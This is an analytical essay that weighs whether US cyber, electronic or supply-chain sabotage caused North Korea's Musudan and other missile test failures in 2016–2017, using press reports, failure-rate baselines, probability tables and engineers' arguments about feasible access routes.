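# Did US sabotage cause North Korea's missile failures of 2016 and 2017?

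## The failed launches and the reported American programme

North Korea launched the Musudan, an intermediate-range ballistic missile also called the Hwasong-10, eight times between April and October 2016, and seven of the launches failed. On 4 March 2017 David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times (*Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program*) that early in 2014 President Barack Obama had ordered the Pentagon to step up its cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests. Cyberattacks work through software and computer networks, while electronic attacks, such as jamming, work through radio and other signals. The reporters suggested that this campaign had contributed to the failures. Jeffrey Lewis, John Schilling, Markus Schiller and other missile analysts replied that new missiles often fail and that these were hard to hack.

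Whether the United States had a programme for sabotaging North Korean missile tests is a separate question from whether that programme caused failures that would not otherwise have happened. A presidential order, a budget line or an official's recollection can support the claim that a programme existed, but some operations that presidents order have no effect. Showing an effect would require linking a particular failure to a particular act of sabotage, or at least showing that the missiles failed more often than they would have without sabotage.

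### The Musudan and its eight launches

The Musudan is a single-stage, liquid-fuelled missile carried on and fired from a truck. According to *BM-25 Musudan (Hwasong-10)*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, North Korea derived it from the R-27, a Soviet submarine-launched missile that NATO called the SS-N-6. North Korea also copied the R-27's 4D10 engine, which burns more energetic propellants than the kerosene in the country's older Scud and Nodong missiles. These propellants give the Musudan a longer range without making it much bigger.

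CSIS puts the Musudan's range at 2,500 to 4,000 km. Guam, which has American bases, is about 3,400 km from North Korea, and the missile was probably built largely to reach it. It is less certain that it could. In *Analysis of North Korea's Musudan Missile Test*, the physicist David Wright (2016) estimated from the one successful flight that the missile could travel about 3,000 km with the payload it carried, but nobody outside North Korea knew how much that payload weighed. Whatever its range, a missile small enough to hide in a cave and drive into position is much harder to find and bomb than one that needs a fixed launch pad.

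Washington had a further reason to care about the Musudan's engine. Schilling, an aerospace engineer, pointed out in 38 North's *A Partial Success for the Musudan* (2016) that the KN-08 and KN-14, two intercontinental missiles then under development, used clusters of the same engine. Problems with it could therefore also affect a missile meant to reach the American mainland.

North Korea paraded the Musudan in 2010 but did not fly it until April 2016. Published lists of the launches give different dates, mostly because of time zones. U.S. Strategic Command, the military headquarters in Nebraska that tracked the launches, gave their times in US Central time, and seven of the eight fell on the previous calendar day there. The table uses Seoul time throughout. *USSTRATCOM Detects, Tracks North Korean Missile Launch* (2016) was the first of the command's six notices; the others are dated 28 April,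 31 May, 21 June, 15 October and 20 October.

| Launch | Date and time in Seoul, 2016 | Place | What observers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 April, 5:33 a.m. | East coast | Fiery failure at or just after launch; accounts differ |
| 2 | 28 April, 6:43 a.m. | Wonsan | Crashed within seconds |
| 3 | 28 April, 7:24 p.m. | Wonsan | Failed; few details |
| 4 | 31 May, 5:30 a.m. | Wonsan | Failed; by one unconfirmed account, exploded on its launcher |
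| 5 | 22 June, 5:56 a.m. | Wonsan | Broke up about 150 km downrange |
| 6 | 22 June, 8:03 a.m. | Wonsan | Flew 400 km on a very steep path, rising above 1,000 km |
| 7 | 15 October, 12:33 p.m. | Near Kusong | Exploded soon after liftoff; presumed Musudan |
| 8 | 20 October, 7:00 a.m. | Near Kusong | Exploded after liftoff; presumed Musudan |

CSIS dates the last two launches to 9 and 19 October. The 19th is the American date of launch 8, but the 9th looks like a mistake, because launch 7 did not fall on that date in any time zone. Strategic Command timed launch 7 at 10:33 p.m. Central time on 14 October. *DPRK's test-launch of mid-range ballistic missile ends in failure* (People's Daily Online, 2016) reports that South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff timed it at about 12:33 p.m. Korean time on the 15th, which is the same minute.

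What happened to the missiles is harder to establish. A Pentagon spokesman said only that launch 1 was a "fiery, catastrophic attempt". An Associated Press story in the Observer-Reporter repeated an unsourced South Korean report that the missile exploded in the air a few seconds after liftoff. In CNN's *South Korea: North Korea missile launch failed* (2016), an American official said there was no evidence that it had reached flight. *North Korea Tests Land, Sea Missiles* (2016), in Arms Control Today, reported that it diverted from a normal trajectory. The disagreement matters because a missile that burns on its launcher and one that veers off course point to different faults and different kinds of sabotage.

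The next three launches are no better documented. A South Korean official told Reuters, in a report carried by The Wire, that launch 2 crashed within seconds, and said little about launch 3 except that it also failed. An unidentified government source told the news agency Yonhap that the missile in launch 4 blew up on its launcher as soon as the crew pressed the button. The Associated Press reported in *South Korea says North Korea missile launch likely failed* (2016) that South Korea's military could not confirm this.

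More is known about the two launches of 22 June. North Korean photographs showed eight lattice-like fins around the base of the missile, which earlier pictures lacked. Schilling thought they were a hurried fix by engineers who had guessed that their changes to the Soviet design had made the missile unstable early in flight. If he was right, the North Koreans attributed the spring failures to a fault in their own design. The first missile broke up, but the second flew well two hours later, which gives their diagnosis some support.

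The count of seven failures is itself uncertain. North Korea said that it had destroyed launch 5 on purpose. Wright thought this possible, since 150 km is roughly where the engine would have burned out, and a missile on a normal trajectory would have flown over Japan. Schilling called it clearly a failure. Lewis was not persuaded that the missiles launched in October were Musudans. In Yonhap's *N. Korea's failed missile tests could have involved KN-08* (2016), he pointed to satellite images of burn scars much larger than those from the earlier tests, and put the odds that these were KN-08s at perhaps even. Without the two October launches, the Musudan's record is five failures in six.

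Three more launches failed in the spring of 2017. A missile launched near Wonsan on 22 March exploded within seconds, according to CSIS's *North Korea Missile Launch Fails*. Another, launched near Sinpo on 16 April, blew up almost immediately, according to U.S. Forces Korea's *U.S. Pacific Command detects North Korean missile launch* (2017). The third, launched near Pukchang on 29 April, never left North Korean territory, according to a later notice with the same title.

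### "Left of launch"

In Pentagon jargon, anything a defender does before the enemy fires is "left of launch", because it comes to the left of the launch on a timeline. General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the idea official standing on 5 December 2013, when he signed *Vision 2020*, a policy paper on air and missile defence. Geoffrey Weiss (2014) explained in *Seeing 2020* that the paper rejected the habit of equating missile defence with interceptors. Under the policy, the military should first deter an attack, then prevent one by "killing the archer", and only after that try to shoot down the missiles or survive them. Dempsey also asked for more work on "non-kinetic" means, which disable a weapon without hitting it. Weiss listed cyber, directed energy and electronic attack, and expected them to cost far less than interceptors.

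Dempsey did not name North Korea, though Sanger and Broad noticed that a map with his paper showed a North Korean missile heading for the United States. In November 2014 the heads of the Navy and the Army, Admiral Jonathan Greenert and General Ray Odierno, called the existing strategy too costly and urged more use of left-of-launch technology, including cyber, in a memo that VOA later reported. The next spring Admiral William Gortney, who commanded the defence of North America, spoke of "kinetic and non-kinetic options to keep missiles on the rails" (USNI News, 2015). Archer Macy, a retired admiral, said at a talk in 2015 that the Pentagon was trying to develop ways to stop missiles from launching and to interfere with their flight paths or navigation (CNN, *Could the US take out North Korea's missiles before launch?*, 2017).

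On 13 April 2016, the day before the first Musudan launch (Washington time), two officials discussed left-of-launch efforts in the Senate. Brian McKeon (2016), in *Statement of Brian P. McKeon*, defined these as efforts to address missile threats "before they are launched" and said they were under way. Vice Admiral James Syring (2016), the director of the Missile Defense Agency, called left-of-launch missile defeat "game-changing" in *Unclassified Statement of Vice Admiral J.D. Syring, USN*. Both described capabilities still in development. Their statements are weak evidence for or against a secret operation, since neither could have described one in open session.

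McKeon's definition is narrower than Sanger and Broad's, which includes both attacks that begin before the missile reaches the pad and attacks made just as it lifts off. By their account, Obama's order aimed at the opening seconds of flight. The wider definition is the relevant one here because most of the failed Musudans at least reached ignition.

These documents show that the Pentagon wanted to disable missiles by such means and was working on it, but none of them describes an operation against a North Korean test.

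### The Times report

The Times article is the main source on the operation itself. Sanger and Broad wrote that Obama decided to intensify the attacks after concluding that conventional missile defence had failed to protect the continental United States. The United States had spent some $300 billion on missile defence since the Eisenhower years, yet interceptors based in Alaska and California had failed in 56% of their flight tests, under near-perfect conditions. Obama pressed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to do everything they could, and officials took this as permission to try untested technologies. By the same account, the United States had already sped up efforts under George W. Bush to plant defective parts in the supply chain for North Korean missiles.

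The article is more cautious about whether the programme worked than its reputation suggests. It reports that advocates believed the programme had delayed a North Korean intercontinental missile by several years, while other experts had grown sceptical and thought that manufacturing errors, disgruntled insiders or incompetence could explain the failures. It acknowledges that some of the missiles were lost by accident. Most of the later argument was about its statement that "by most accounts, the U.S. program accentuated the failures."

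The article does not say whose accounts these were, or which launches they concerned. The word "accentuated" is also weak enough to fit a programme that spoiled one launch in ten. The evidence that follows is statistical, chiefly the Musudan's 88% failure rate. After talks with the office of the director of national intelligence and with Donald Trump's national security team, the Times withheld details of the methods, so outsiders could not examine how the alleged sabotage worked.

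The chronology is also looser than the article suggests. The Musudan failures came about two years after the order of early 2014, although Sanger and Broad wrote that North Korea's missiles "soon" began to fail at a remarkable pace. North Korea had never flown a Musudan before the order, so there is no earlier record to compare with the failures of 2016.

*A Eureka Moment for Two Times Reporters* (The New York Times, 2017) is Sanger's account of how he and Broad worked. In the late spring of 2016 they were discussing how often North Korea's advanced missiles ended up in the sea. They thought bad luck, bad parts or bad welding might explain it, but they had a hunch that something else was going on. Sanger had written a book on the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, which used a computer worm called Stuxnet to sabotage the equipment controlling Iran's uranium-enrichment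 centrifuges. He wondered whether something similar was being used against North Korea.

The reporters' inquiry lasted eight months. Broad searched the published literature and collected a stack of Pentagon testimony and company documents an inch and a half thick, some of it from Raytheon, which makes missile defences. The reporters then interviewed officials. They took their findings to the intelligence director's office in the last weeks of the Obama administration, and went through them again with Trump's officials after the inauguration.

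Sanger and Broad found plenty of evidence that North Korea was a target. Sanger wrote that the "hard scientific problem" was to determine whether the attacks, rather than poor engineering or insiders working for the West, had caused the failures. He and Broad arrived at "some theories" about how the sabotage worked.

The failures first led the reporters to suspect sabotage, so even a large number of failures cannot independently confirm it. This weakens the case that sabotage had an effect. The documents and the officials' accounts are still evidence about what Washington was doing, regardless of what happened to the missiles.

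### Later support and official silence

The best later support for the programme's existence came from *Fear*, a book by the journalist Bob Woodward published in September 2018. According to a summary in C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military technology, Woodward wrote that the Obama administration had from its outset used cyberattacks against the "command, control, telemetry and guidance systems" of North Korean missiles, before or during test launches. Telemetry is the measurements that a missile radios back in flight. Woodward's start date is about five years before the order that Sanger and Broad described, but the accounts are compatible because Sanger and Broad wrote of stepping up an existing effort. Woodward also described a worry, which the Times had not reported, that China's leaders might think their own country was under attack because North Korea's internet traffic ran through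 it.

Woodward relied on unnamed sources, as the Times largely did, and the same people may have talked to both. Still, two accounts by experienced reporters, together with years of public Pentagon statements about wanting such a capability, make it likely that the programme existed. They are much weaker evidence that it worked, and Woodward called its success mixed.

No American official has confirmed the programme on the record in any of these accounts. When a radio reporter asked John Brennan, the former CIA director, whether there was a Stuxnet for North Korea, he laughed and said "Next question." A few days after the Times article, the law professor Matthew Waxman (2017) noted in *Cyber-Ops and North Korean Missile Systems* that the government was not acknowledging the operations and that their effect on the missiles was unclear. Malcolm Rifkind, a former British foreign secretary, went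 further, telling the BBC that April of "a very strong belief" that American cyberattacks had made several tests fail. He did not say who held the belief or on what grounds.

In a CBS News interview after the failure of 29 April, Trump said that he would rather not discuss whether the United States had been involved, and added that perhaps they were "just not very good missiles". Jared Keller discussed the interview in *Is The Pentagon Really Sabotaging North Korea's Missile Tests With Cyber Attacks?* (2017).

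## How many failures should be expected without sabotage?

Trump's alternative, that the missiles were bad, is a claim about the baseline failure rate, the share of launches that would fail without sabotage. Ordinary engineering problems can explain the Musudan's record if that rate was high, but the record needs some other explanation if the rate was low.

The Times made its statistical case in two articles. In March 2017 Sanger and Broad wrote that "the evidence was in the numbers" and put the Musudan's failure rate at 88%, or seven failures in eight launches. A second article, which followed in April and ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea’s missile program shaken*, compared that rate with a normal failure rate of roughly 5 to 10% for developmental test flights. It also argued that rocket programmes usually fail often at first and improve with experience,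 whereas North Korea's missiles had been reliable for decades and became much less so after the American programme sped up. A claim that the Soviet Union had failed only 13% of the time with the same type of missile also circulated.

### Which launches to count

The 88% failure rate comes from eight launches of one missile in 2016. The Times used the figure more loosely in April, when it wrote that 88% of launches of the North's "most threatening missiles" had self-destructed since the programme accelerated three years earlier. That claim was based on only the same eight launches.

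North Korea's missiles as a whole did much better. Lewis (2017), in *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea’s Missiles?*, reported that 51 of the 66 missiles launched since the start of 2014 had succeeded, or 77%. His figures came from a database that his colleague Shea Cotton maintained. According to NTI's *CNS North Korea Missile Test Database*, it covers only missiles that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Lewis blamed the failures on the wide array of new missiles that North Korea was developing.

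Twelve of the 15 failures came from four new systems: five from the Musudan, three from a submarine-launched missile, two from an unidentified intercontinental missile and two from a new anti-ship missile. Cotton, in *Understanding North Korea's Missile Tests*, found only two failures in 33 launches of the older Scuds and Nodongs since Kim Jong Un took power. But he defined a failure as an explosion in flight, so a missile that flew on and missed its target would count as a success.

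Lewis counts five Musudan failures and the Times counts seven, almost certainly because Lewis lists two of the same launches as failures of an "unidentified" intercontinental missile. He had argued the previous autumn that the two October launches might have been KN-08s. Wright (2016) left open whether they were Musudans, writing in *An Upcoming Missile Launch by North Korea?* that North Korea had tested the Musudan "either six or eight times". After the first successful flight of the Hwasong-12, an intermediate-range missile with a different engine, Schilling wrote for 38 North (2017) that he saw no solid evidence that the October missiles were Musudans and that they might have been early Hwasong-12s. CSIS's *North Korea Missile Launches* still lists both as Musudans.

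The count also depends on launch 5, which broke up 150 km downrange. Schilling first called it a failure, then counted it as a partial success in 38 North's *Musudan Could Be Operational Sooner Than Expected* (2016). The Musudan failed in four of six launches on the most generous reading and seven of eight on the harshest.

Lewis's count refutes the idea that North Korean missiles in general were failing often, but it is weaker evidence against what Sanger and Broad suggested. An operation meant to delay an intercontinental missile would concentrate on new long-range designs rather than Scuds. New designs also fail more often without sabotage, so we would expect failures to be concentrated there whether or not sabotage occurred.

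### Where the 13% and the 5 to 10% come from

The 13% figure is hard to trace. Business Insider's *The US has been conducting a secret cyberwar against North Korea's nukes* attributes it to the Times, but the March article, as it appears in the Anchorage Daily News, does not contain it. The figure probably comes from the R-27's service record. According to *R-27 / SS-N-6 SERB*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet navy fired 492 of these missiles between 1968 and 1988, and 429 succeeded. The other 63, or 12.8%, failed.

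If this is the source, it compares a finished weapon that had two decades of service with a missile on its first flights. The R-27's own development is a fairer standard. Between June 1966 and April 1967, Soviet engineers launched 17 missiles from a ground platform, and five failed, a rate of 29%. When they adapted the missile to attack ships, four of 20 ground launches failed, according to Missilery.info's *R-27 submarine ballistic missile (4K10, RSM-25)*. The expected failure rate for the Musudan was probably higher, because the Soviet engineers were testing their own design with parts from their own suppliers.

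The Times credited the 5 to 10% failure rate to unnamed experts and said it held even for Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk, though Musk's company SpaceX lost its first three rockets. Some programmes do about that well: StrategyPage (2016) puts the development failures of two American submarine missiles, Trident I and Trident II, at 13% and 2%. But it reports that about half of the 27 test launches of Russia's Bulava, another submarine missile, failed wholly or partly. The Soviet MR-UR-100, an intercontinental missile of the 1970s, failed in seven of its 40 test launches, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *MR-UR-100 missile*. So 5 to 10% looks like the record of an experienced and well-funded programme. It is also an average over a whole series of tests, and the Times acknowledged in the same article that early flights fail more often than later ones.

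Lewis and Schilling both cited early American rockets. Lewis wrote that the Redstone, the Army missile that later carried Alan Shepard into space, failed in nine of its first ten launches. That figure is unconfirmed, but the argument doesn't depend on it. In 38 North's *Three (or Four) Strikes for the Musudan?*, Schilling described Project Vanguard, an American attempt to launch a satellite under intense political pressure. He wrote that its engineers made six attempts, roughly a month apart, and reached orbit once, which is correct for December 1957 to June 1958. Vanguard is a single case, and Schilling picked it because it went badly, but it shows that a competent country in a hurry can fail in five of six attempts.

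### Did North Korea's record get worse?

The argument from timing works only if North Korea had a good missile record before 2014. Sanger and Broad quoted Timothy McCarthy, an analyst at the Middlebury Institute, who wrote in 2001 that the country's record appeared "completely unique in the history of missile development and production". They meant the quote to show how far the programme had fallen, but the early record could equally have been the anomaly.

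The early missiles have a worse record in Cotton's history. North Korea made 15 known missile launches under Kim Il Sung, who ruled until 1994, and at least a third failed catastrophically. Its large space rockets then failed in 1998, 2006, 2009 and April 2012 before one succeeded in December 2012. All these launches took place before Obama's order. The Bush administration was reportedly already planting bad parts by 2006, so sabotage may have contributed to the failures from that year on, but the earlier failures predate that effort too.

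North Korea's reputation rested on the missiles it sold abroad, mainly Scuds and Nodongs, and those stayed reliable. From 2016, however, it was also flying several designs that it had never flown before. Flying new designs can raise a programme's overall failure rate even if its old missiles are as dependable as ever.

Analysts have also long disagreed about who built the early missiles. *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program* (Wertz and Lewis 2013, updated by Lewis in 2024) describes the German engineer Robert Schmucker's view that nearly everything in them came from Russia. Others credit North Korea with much more of the work. If Schmucker was right, the early successes are better evidence of Soviet workmanship than of North Korea's, and the later failures may have begun when North Korean engineers had to manage alone.

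The Musudan had no earlier record to compare its failures with. A sudden decline in a missile with an established record would have been much better evidence of sabotage.

### How the baseline changes the odds

If each launch fails independently with the same probability *p*, the probability of at least seven failures in eight launches is 8*p*⁷(1 − *p*) + *p*⁸. The first term is the probability of exactly seven failures, which can happen in eight ways, and the second is the probability that all eight launches fail.

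The table gives the result for four baselines. It also shows the odds if the two October launches were not Musudans, and the odds if the first four missiles shared a single fault, so that either all four failed or none did.

| Baseline failure rate | At least 7 of 8 fail, launches independent | At least 5 of 6 fail, launches independent | At least 7 of 8 fail, first four share one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
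| 13% (R-27 in service) | 4 in a million | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 29% (R-27 in development) | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |
| 50% (roughly the Bulava) | 3.5% | 11% | 16% |
| 80% (roughly Vanguard) | 50% | 66% | 66% |

The Musudan's seven failures in eight launches would be almost impossible by chance if the expected failure rate without sabotage was 13%, but they are what one would expect if it was 80%. The eight launches cannot show which baseline is right, so inferring sabotage from the 88% failure rate requires assuming a low baseline.

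Even at the R-27's 29% failure rate in development, rather than its rate in service, seven failures in eight independent launches would happen only about once in 900 tries. Critics of the Times therefore need reasons to think that this missile was unusually likely to fail, even for a new missile, or that its failures were linked.

The assumption that launches are independent is the weaker of the two. Missiles from one production line share designs, suppliers and mistakes, so if a design fault destroys the first missile and nobody corrects it, the next will probably fail too. Four such failures are then closer to one independent failure than to four. In the table, treating the spring launches this way raises the odds of those failures more than 200-fold at a 13% baseline, although the odds remain low.

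### Why the Musudan was likely to fail

The Musudan's engine is one reason to expect failures without sabotage. To fit the R-27 into a submarine, its designers shortened it by putting the 4D10 engine inside the fuel tank, and Wertz and Lewis judge that this layout "likely contributed" to the Musudan's poor record. According to Missilery.info, Soviet builders fixed the engine in place entirely by welding and soldering, so nobody could service or check it afterwards, and a bad joint could stay hidden until the engine fired. North Korean technicians copying the work had far less practice than the Soviet factory, which had time to master it while building some 1,800 of these missiles.

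North Korea fired a pair of these engines on a test stand in early April 2016, apparently without damage. Schilling cautioned that an engine that runs well on the ground can still fail in flight, because acceleration can disturb the flow of propellant. He added that any original Soviet hardware would by then have been at least 40 years old. Copying the parts is also difficult, because Soviet drawings assume Russian materials and technicians. He had seen rocket engines fail only because their production moved from England to Ireland.

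North Korea also modified the R-27 design for the Musudan, lengthening the propellant tanks by two to three metres to gain range. Schilling estimates that this raised the missile's weight from 14.2 to about 19.3 tonnes. Because the engine stayed the same, its thrust fell from about 1.8 times the missile's weight to about 1.35 times. The Musudan therefore climbs slowly, scorching its launch truck and spending longer at the low speeds where steering is hardest.

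Lengthening the missile also made it less stable. A rocket flies straight most easily when the air pushes on it behind its centre of gravity, as it does on an arrow's feathers. 38 North's *North Korea's Musudan Missile*, a simulation study based on photographs and the known dimensions of the R-27, found that the longer body moved the centre of that push forward by more than it moved the centre of gravity, leaving very little margin for error. Grid fins at the tail move the centre of the push back again, but they add drag.

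This makes Schilling's account of the fins plausible, but it is still an inference. A reader who replied to him suspected that the fins had been there from the start, and that the spring missiles had failed before reaching the speed at which fins help. Aerodynamic instability also could not explain a missile that blew up on its launcher, as launch 4 may have done, so there was probably at least one other fault.

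Flight tests exist to expose design faults, but Wertz and Lewis believe that North Korea put the Musudan into service without ever having flown it, which they call "extremely unusual". Satellites had photographed missiles of this kind near Pyongyang in 2003, so any design faults could have gone unnoticed for perhaps 13 years.

North Korea also rushed, making the first four Musudan launches in less than seven weeks. Schilling thought that engineers need at least several months to find and fix the cause of a rocket failure, and that trying again sooner almost guarantees another. North Korea had previously waited between several months and a year. He compared this with a modern American Atlas rocket that had a minor engine problem that spring. It still completed its mission, but its operators postponed further launches for at least three months. Wright suspected that North Korean missiles might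 not send back detailed flight data, in which case the engineers could do little except keep launching until something worked.

By October Schilling had come to see some sense in the haste. He wrote that a fast schedule makes each test more likely to fail but lets engineers learn more in a given time. Whether or not the haste made sense, the spring launches were likely to fail, and anyone who had known the schedule in advance would have predicted several failures in a row.

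This evidence doesn't establish an exact baseline failure rate. For the first four launches, the rate was probably well above 50%, because the missile was new and altered, and its builders left almost no time to find out why it had failed. For the later launches, the rate is unknown. A record this bad is unsurprising under those conditions, even without sabotage.

Sabotage is still possible if the Musudan was unreliable to begin with, but the less reliable it was, the harder sabotage is to detect from its failures. Suppose the missile would have failed 80% of the time on its own, and American interference raised this to 90%. The chance of exactly seven failures in eight launches would be 34% without interference and 38% with it, so the record would barely help us tell the two cases apart. If the missile would have failed only 50% of the time on its own, the chance without interference would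 be 3%, and the contrast with 38% would be much sharper.

In April, the Times wrote that it was nearly impossible to tell whether sabotage had caused any individual failure, but that the sheer frequency of the failures suggested sabotage behind "at least some" of them. Sabotage may have caused some of the failures, but their frequency alone is poor evidence that it did.

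## Could an attack have reached the missiles?

Sabotage could have caused a failure only if someone reached the missile or the parts, factory machines or computers behind it. The Times withheld the methods, so the public argument about access comes mostly from engineers working out what was feasible. Within days of the March article, Schiller and Hayes wrote in *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?* (2017) that cyberattacks were an improbable cause of the failures. Schiller is an aerospace engineer in Munich, and Hayes directs the Nautilus Institute, a security research group. Schilling reached a similar view that April in 38 North's *How to Hack and Not Hack a Missile* (2017), though he took some kinds of sabotage more seriously than they did.

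### The guidance system

A missile's guidance system measures its motion and steers it. Someone who tampered with the system could send the missile off course, or make it turn so hard that it broke up.

Schiller and Hayes pointed out that a hacker can only attack guidance that runs on software, and some missiles' guidance uses none. The Scud B steers by a mechanical system close to that of the German V-2 of the Second World War, and the Nodong uses the same type. Schiller and Hayes thought this type could not be hacked. They believed the Musudan was probably immune too, because if it was based on the R-27, "the chances are high" that it kept the R-27's guidance, which they took to be mechanical 1960s technology.

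That was an inference from the missile's descent from the Soviet R-27, since no outsider is known to have examined a Musudan. A photograph North Korea released nine months earlier, in June 2016, counts against it. The photograph shows Kim Jong Un in front of a Musudan with its nose section off and its guidance package visible. Schilling wrote for 38 North that the package "clearly isn't" the Soviet system. The R-27's designers had set a bulky guidance unit into a hollow at the top of the propellant tank, whereas the North Koreans had fitted smaller electronics into the narrow space above an ordinary tank dome. He thought modern, imported commercial electronics would explain the smaller size.

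The picture was too coarse for him to identify any component, so it does not show that the Musudan ran software. In 2017 he still thought its guidance might be hardwired, except for the details of the trajectory. But those details usually come from a computer, and Schiller and Hayes's word "hack-proof" is too strong for a system that nobody outside North Korea had inspected.

The photograph does not refute Schiller and Hayes's other argument. An attacker would have to know which software the missile used, write code that worked with it, and get that code into the missile unnoticed. Schiller and Hayes doubted that the United States even knew which software was involved, and they thought it very unlikely that the missiles had Wi-Fi or an internet connection. North Korea had also had years of warning, because the press had described the Stuxnet attack on Iran by January 2011.

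An attack on guidance would most likely make a missile veer. Launch 1 veered if Arms Control Today was right that it diverted from a normal trajectory, and launch 2, which crashed within seconds, might have veered too. However, an aerodynamically unstable missile also veers and crashes, and the fins on the June missiles suggest that North Korea's engineers thought instability was a problem.

### The launch link and radio interference

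According to Schilling, a ballistic missile's only connection to the outside world is a cable to a secure launch control centre, and that link ends when the launch begins. An attacker would therefore need to get malware into the launch equipment beforehand. Chatham House's *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (2019) describes how such code could lie dormant for months or years until a set time or a trigger activated it, then disrupt the launch or the flight path.

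Malware of this kind could stop a missile from igniting or give it the wrong instructions. Schilling thought that software probably doesn't control the parts that can explode, so it is harder to see how malware could blow a missile up. Nobody reported a Musudan that failed to ignite in 2016, but a missile that never ignites produces no flame for satellites to detect, so such an attack might not appear among the eight launches.

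Schiller and Hayes answered only the claim about hacking, which leaves a gap in their case because the Times had also reported electronic attack. Jamming a missile doesn't require putting software in it, but the jammer must be within range at the right moment. That is difficult when the launchers move around, although the first six Musudans all flew from the east coast.

Jamming also works only on a missile that depends on radio signals. CSIS lists the Musudan's guidance as inertial, meaning it steers by its own motion sensors, so jamming would leave it on course. A radio-triggered self-destruct device, which many test missiles carry, would be an exception. North Korea said it destroyed launch 5 on purpose, which hints at such a device, but nobody outside the country has established that the Musudan had one.

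Jamming could more easily have disrupted the telemetry or the tracking radars. This would not bring a missile down, but it would deny engineers the data they needed to find a fault, and the next missile might then fail for the same reason. Wright suggests that the missiles sent back little data in the first place, which would be hard to tell apart from the effects of jamming.

The systems that Woodward named as American targets are among these difficult ones, and the mixed success he reported is roughly what one would expect from the engineers' arguments. He did not name parts or factories, where the engineers thought sabotage was more likely to work.

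### Imported parts

The argument that the missiles' guidance was too old-fashioned to hack doesn't apply to the defective parts that the Bush administration reportedly planted, since a weak valve or a cracked bearing can make a missile fail even if no one tampers with its software. A saboteur could also plant such parts without being anywhere near North Korea.

Saboteurs would need to know what North Korea was buying and through whom. A panel of experts reporting to the UN Security Council (2014) studied the wreckage of an Unha-3 space rocket that South Korea had salvaged in December 2012. The panel identified 14 types of foreign-made component, including British pressure and temperature sensors, Swiss power converters and about 30 American amplifiers. It also found a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase. In 38 North's *Newly Revealed Missiles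 and a Failed Test* (2017), a briefing transcript, Schilling said that much of the rocket's guidance and control hardware used such commercial parts. Some of the electronics may have had other uses, since the panel also found a camera and a video decoder.

Nearly all of these were ordinary goods. The panel traced the supply chain of only one type, the five pressure sensors. A Taiwan-registered buyer already known for illicit exports to North Korea had acquired them in 2006 and 2010. Every manufacturer the panel contacted denied selling to North Korea, which evidently bought over the counter or through middlemen.

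An intelligence service could tamper with parts as they pass through middlemen, and a middleman with a record of smuggling to North Korea would be an obvious first target. Joseph Bermudez, an imagery analyst at the same briefing, thought that intercepting and modifying imported components would be a better way to hurt the programme than attacking the missile. He said the programme was getting small items such as resistors, valves and tubing from abroad, though he knew of no firm proof that it imported major subsystems. Schilling, however, suspected that North Korean agents bought electronics from whoever was selling, and nobody can doctor every batch of a mass-produced chip. He wrote that to plant a flaw in the missile's electronics, the attacker would have to know which components North Korea used and how, and find a way to reach them. He considered that "too many 'ifs'" for confidence.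 Schiller and Hayes also rated the chances as low, but they considered only malware in imported parts, not bad metal or faulty valves.

The United States has reportedly used the method against Iran. *Missile Sabotage by Covert Means* (Lin, 2019) discusses a Times report that the Trump administration had accelerated a secret programme to slip faulty parts and materials into Iran's aerospace supply chains. Sanger and Broad wrote that report too, so it does not independently support their account of North Korea. It also does not show that any faulty part reached a Musudan.

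Bad parts could cause almost any kind of failure, including a fire on the launcher, an explosion after liftoff or a break-up far downrange. They are therefore consistent with all seven of the Musudan's failures, but they would be consistent with nearly any other seven. A bad batch could also explain why several missiles failed in a row that spring, but so could a design fault.

The Bush administration's effort began long before Obama's order, so flawed parts could have been in Musudans for years before the first one flew. American sabotage could therefore have caused failures in 2016 even if the stepped-up programme contributed nothing.

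### Factory machines and test computers

Schilling thought that a successful cyberattack would probably target something other than the missile, as Stuxnet had targeted a plant and not a weapon. North Korea boasts of its computer-controlled milling machines, and an attacker who got into one might make it cut parts slightly wrong. Ovens that harden metal might be vulnerable too, and a small change in temperature could produce parts that look perfect but break under load.

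The UN panel found that North Korea still depended on foreign suppliers for precision machine tools, so someone could have tampered with them before delivery. In one case, American prosecutors charged a Taiwanese trader, Alex Tsai, and his son over the export of a machine tool in 2009 and 2010. The panel thought the tool was highly likely to have been meant for North Korea.

Defective components from a hacked factory would mostly fail in ground tests, and outsiders would never see those failures. Schilling observed that North Korea had shown a mock-up of the KN-08 in 2012 but had no successful ground test until 2016. He said sabotage would look like this, but did not claim it was the cause. Defects subtle enough to pass ground tests would make only some missiles fail in flight. The Musudan's record of one good flight among many failures is consistent with such sabotage, but equally consistent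 with poor workmanship.

Computers that support the tests were another possible target. North Korea's engineers almost certainly use foreign-built ones to plan trajectories and interpret telemetry, according to Schilling, and somebody has to program the guidance system before each flight. A crude attack on these machines might send a missile off course. A more sophisticated one would mislead the engineers about what had happened, so that they trusted a defective missile or tried to fix a sound one. If they trusted a defective missile, outsiders would see what looked like a run of successes, the opposite of what they saw in 2016.

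Getting into any of these computers would be slow because North Korea uses few of them and runs its own tightly controlled operating systems. Bermudez added that the latest version blocked USB sticks, which had carried several earlier attacks into isolated networks elsewhere.

### The failed attempt of 2009 and 2010

Reuters reported in 2015 that the National Security Agency had led a malware attack on North Korea's nuclear programme, at about the same time as the Stuxnet attack on Iran, but that it had failed (*US tried Stuxnet-style campaign against North Korea but failed*, The Star). One intelligence source said Stuxnet's developers had built a related virus that would activate on machines with Korean-language settings. A former senior official said the Americans could not access the core machines because of North Korea's secrecy and the extreme isolation of its communications.

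The difficulty seems to have been delivering the virus rather than building it. North Korea probably ran its centrifuges with the same Siemens software as Iran, so the virus would have needed little change. "But you still need to get it in," said Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. David Albright, who studies North Korea's nuclear programme, thought the Americans had probably tried to deliver it through suppliers in Iran, Pakistan or China.

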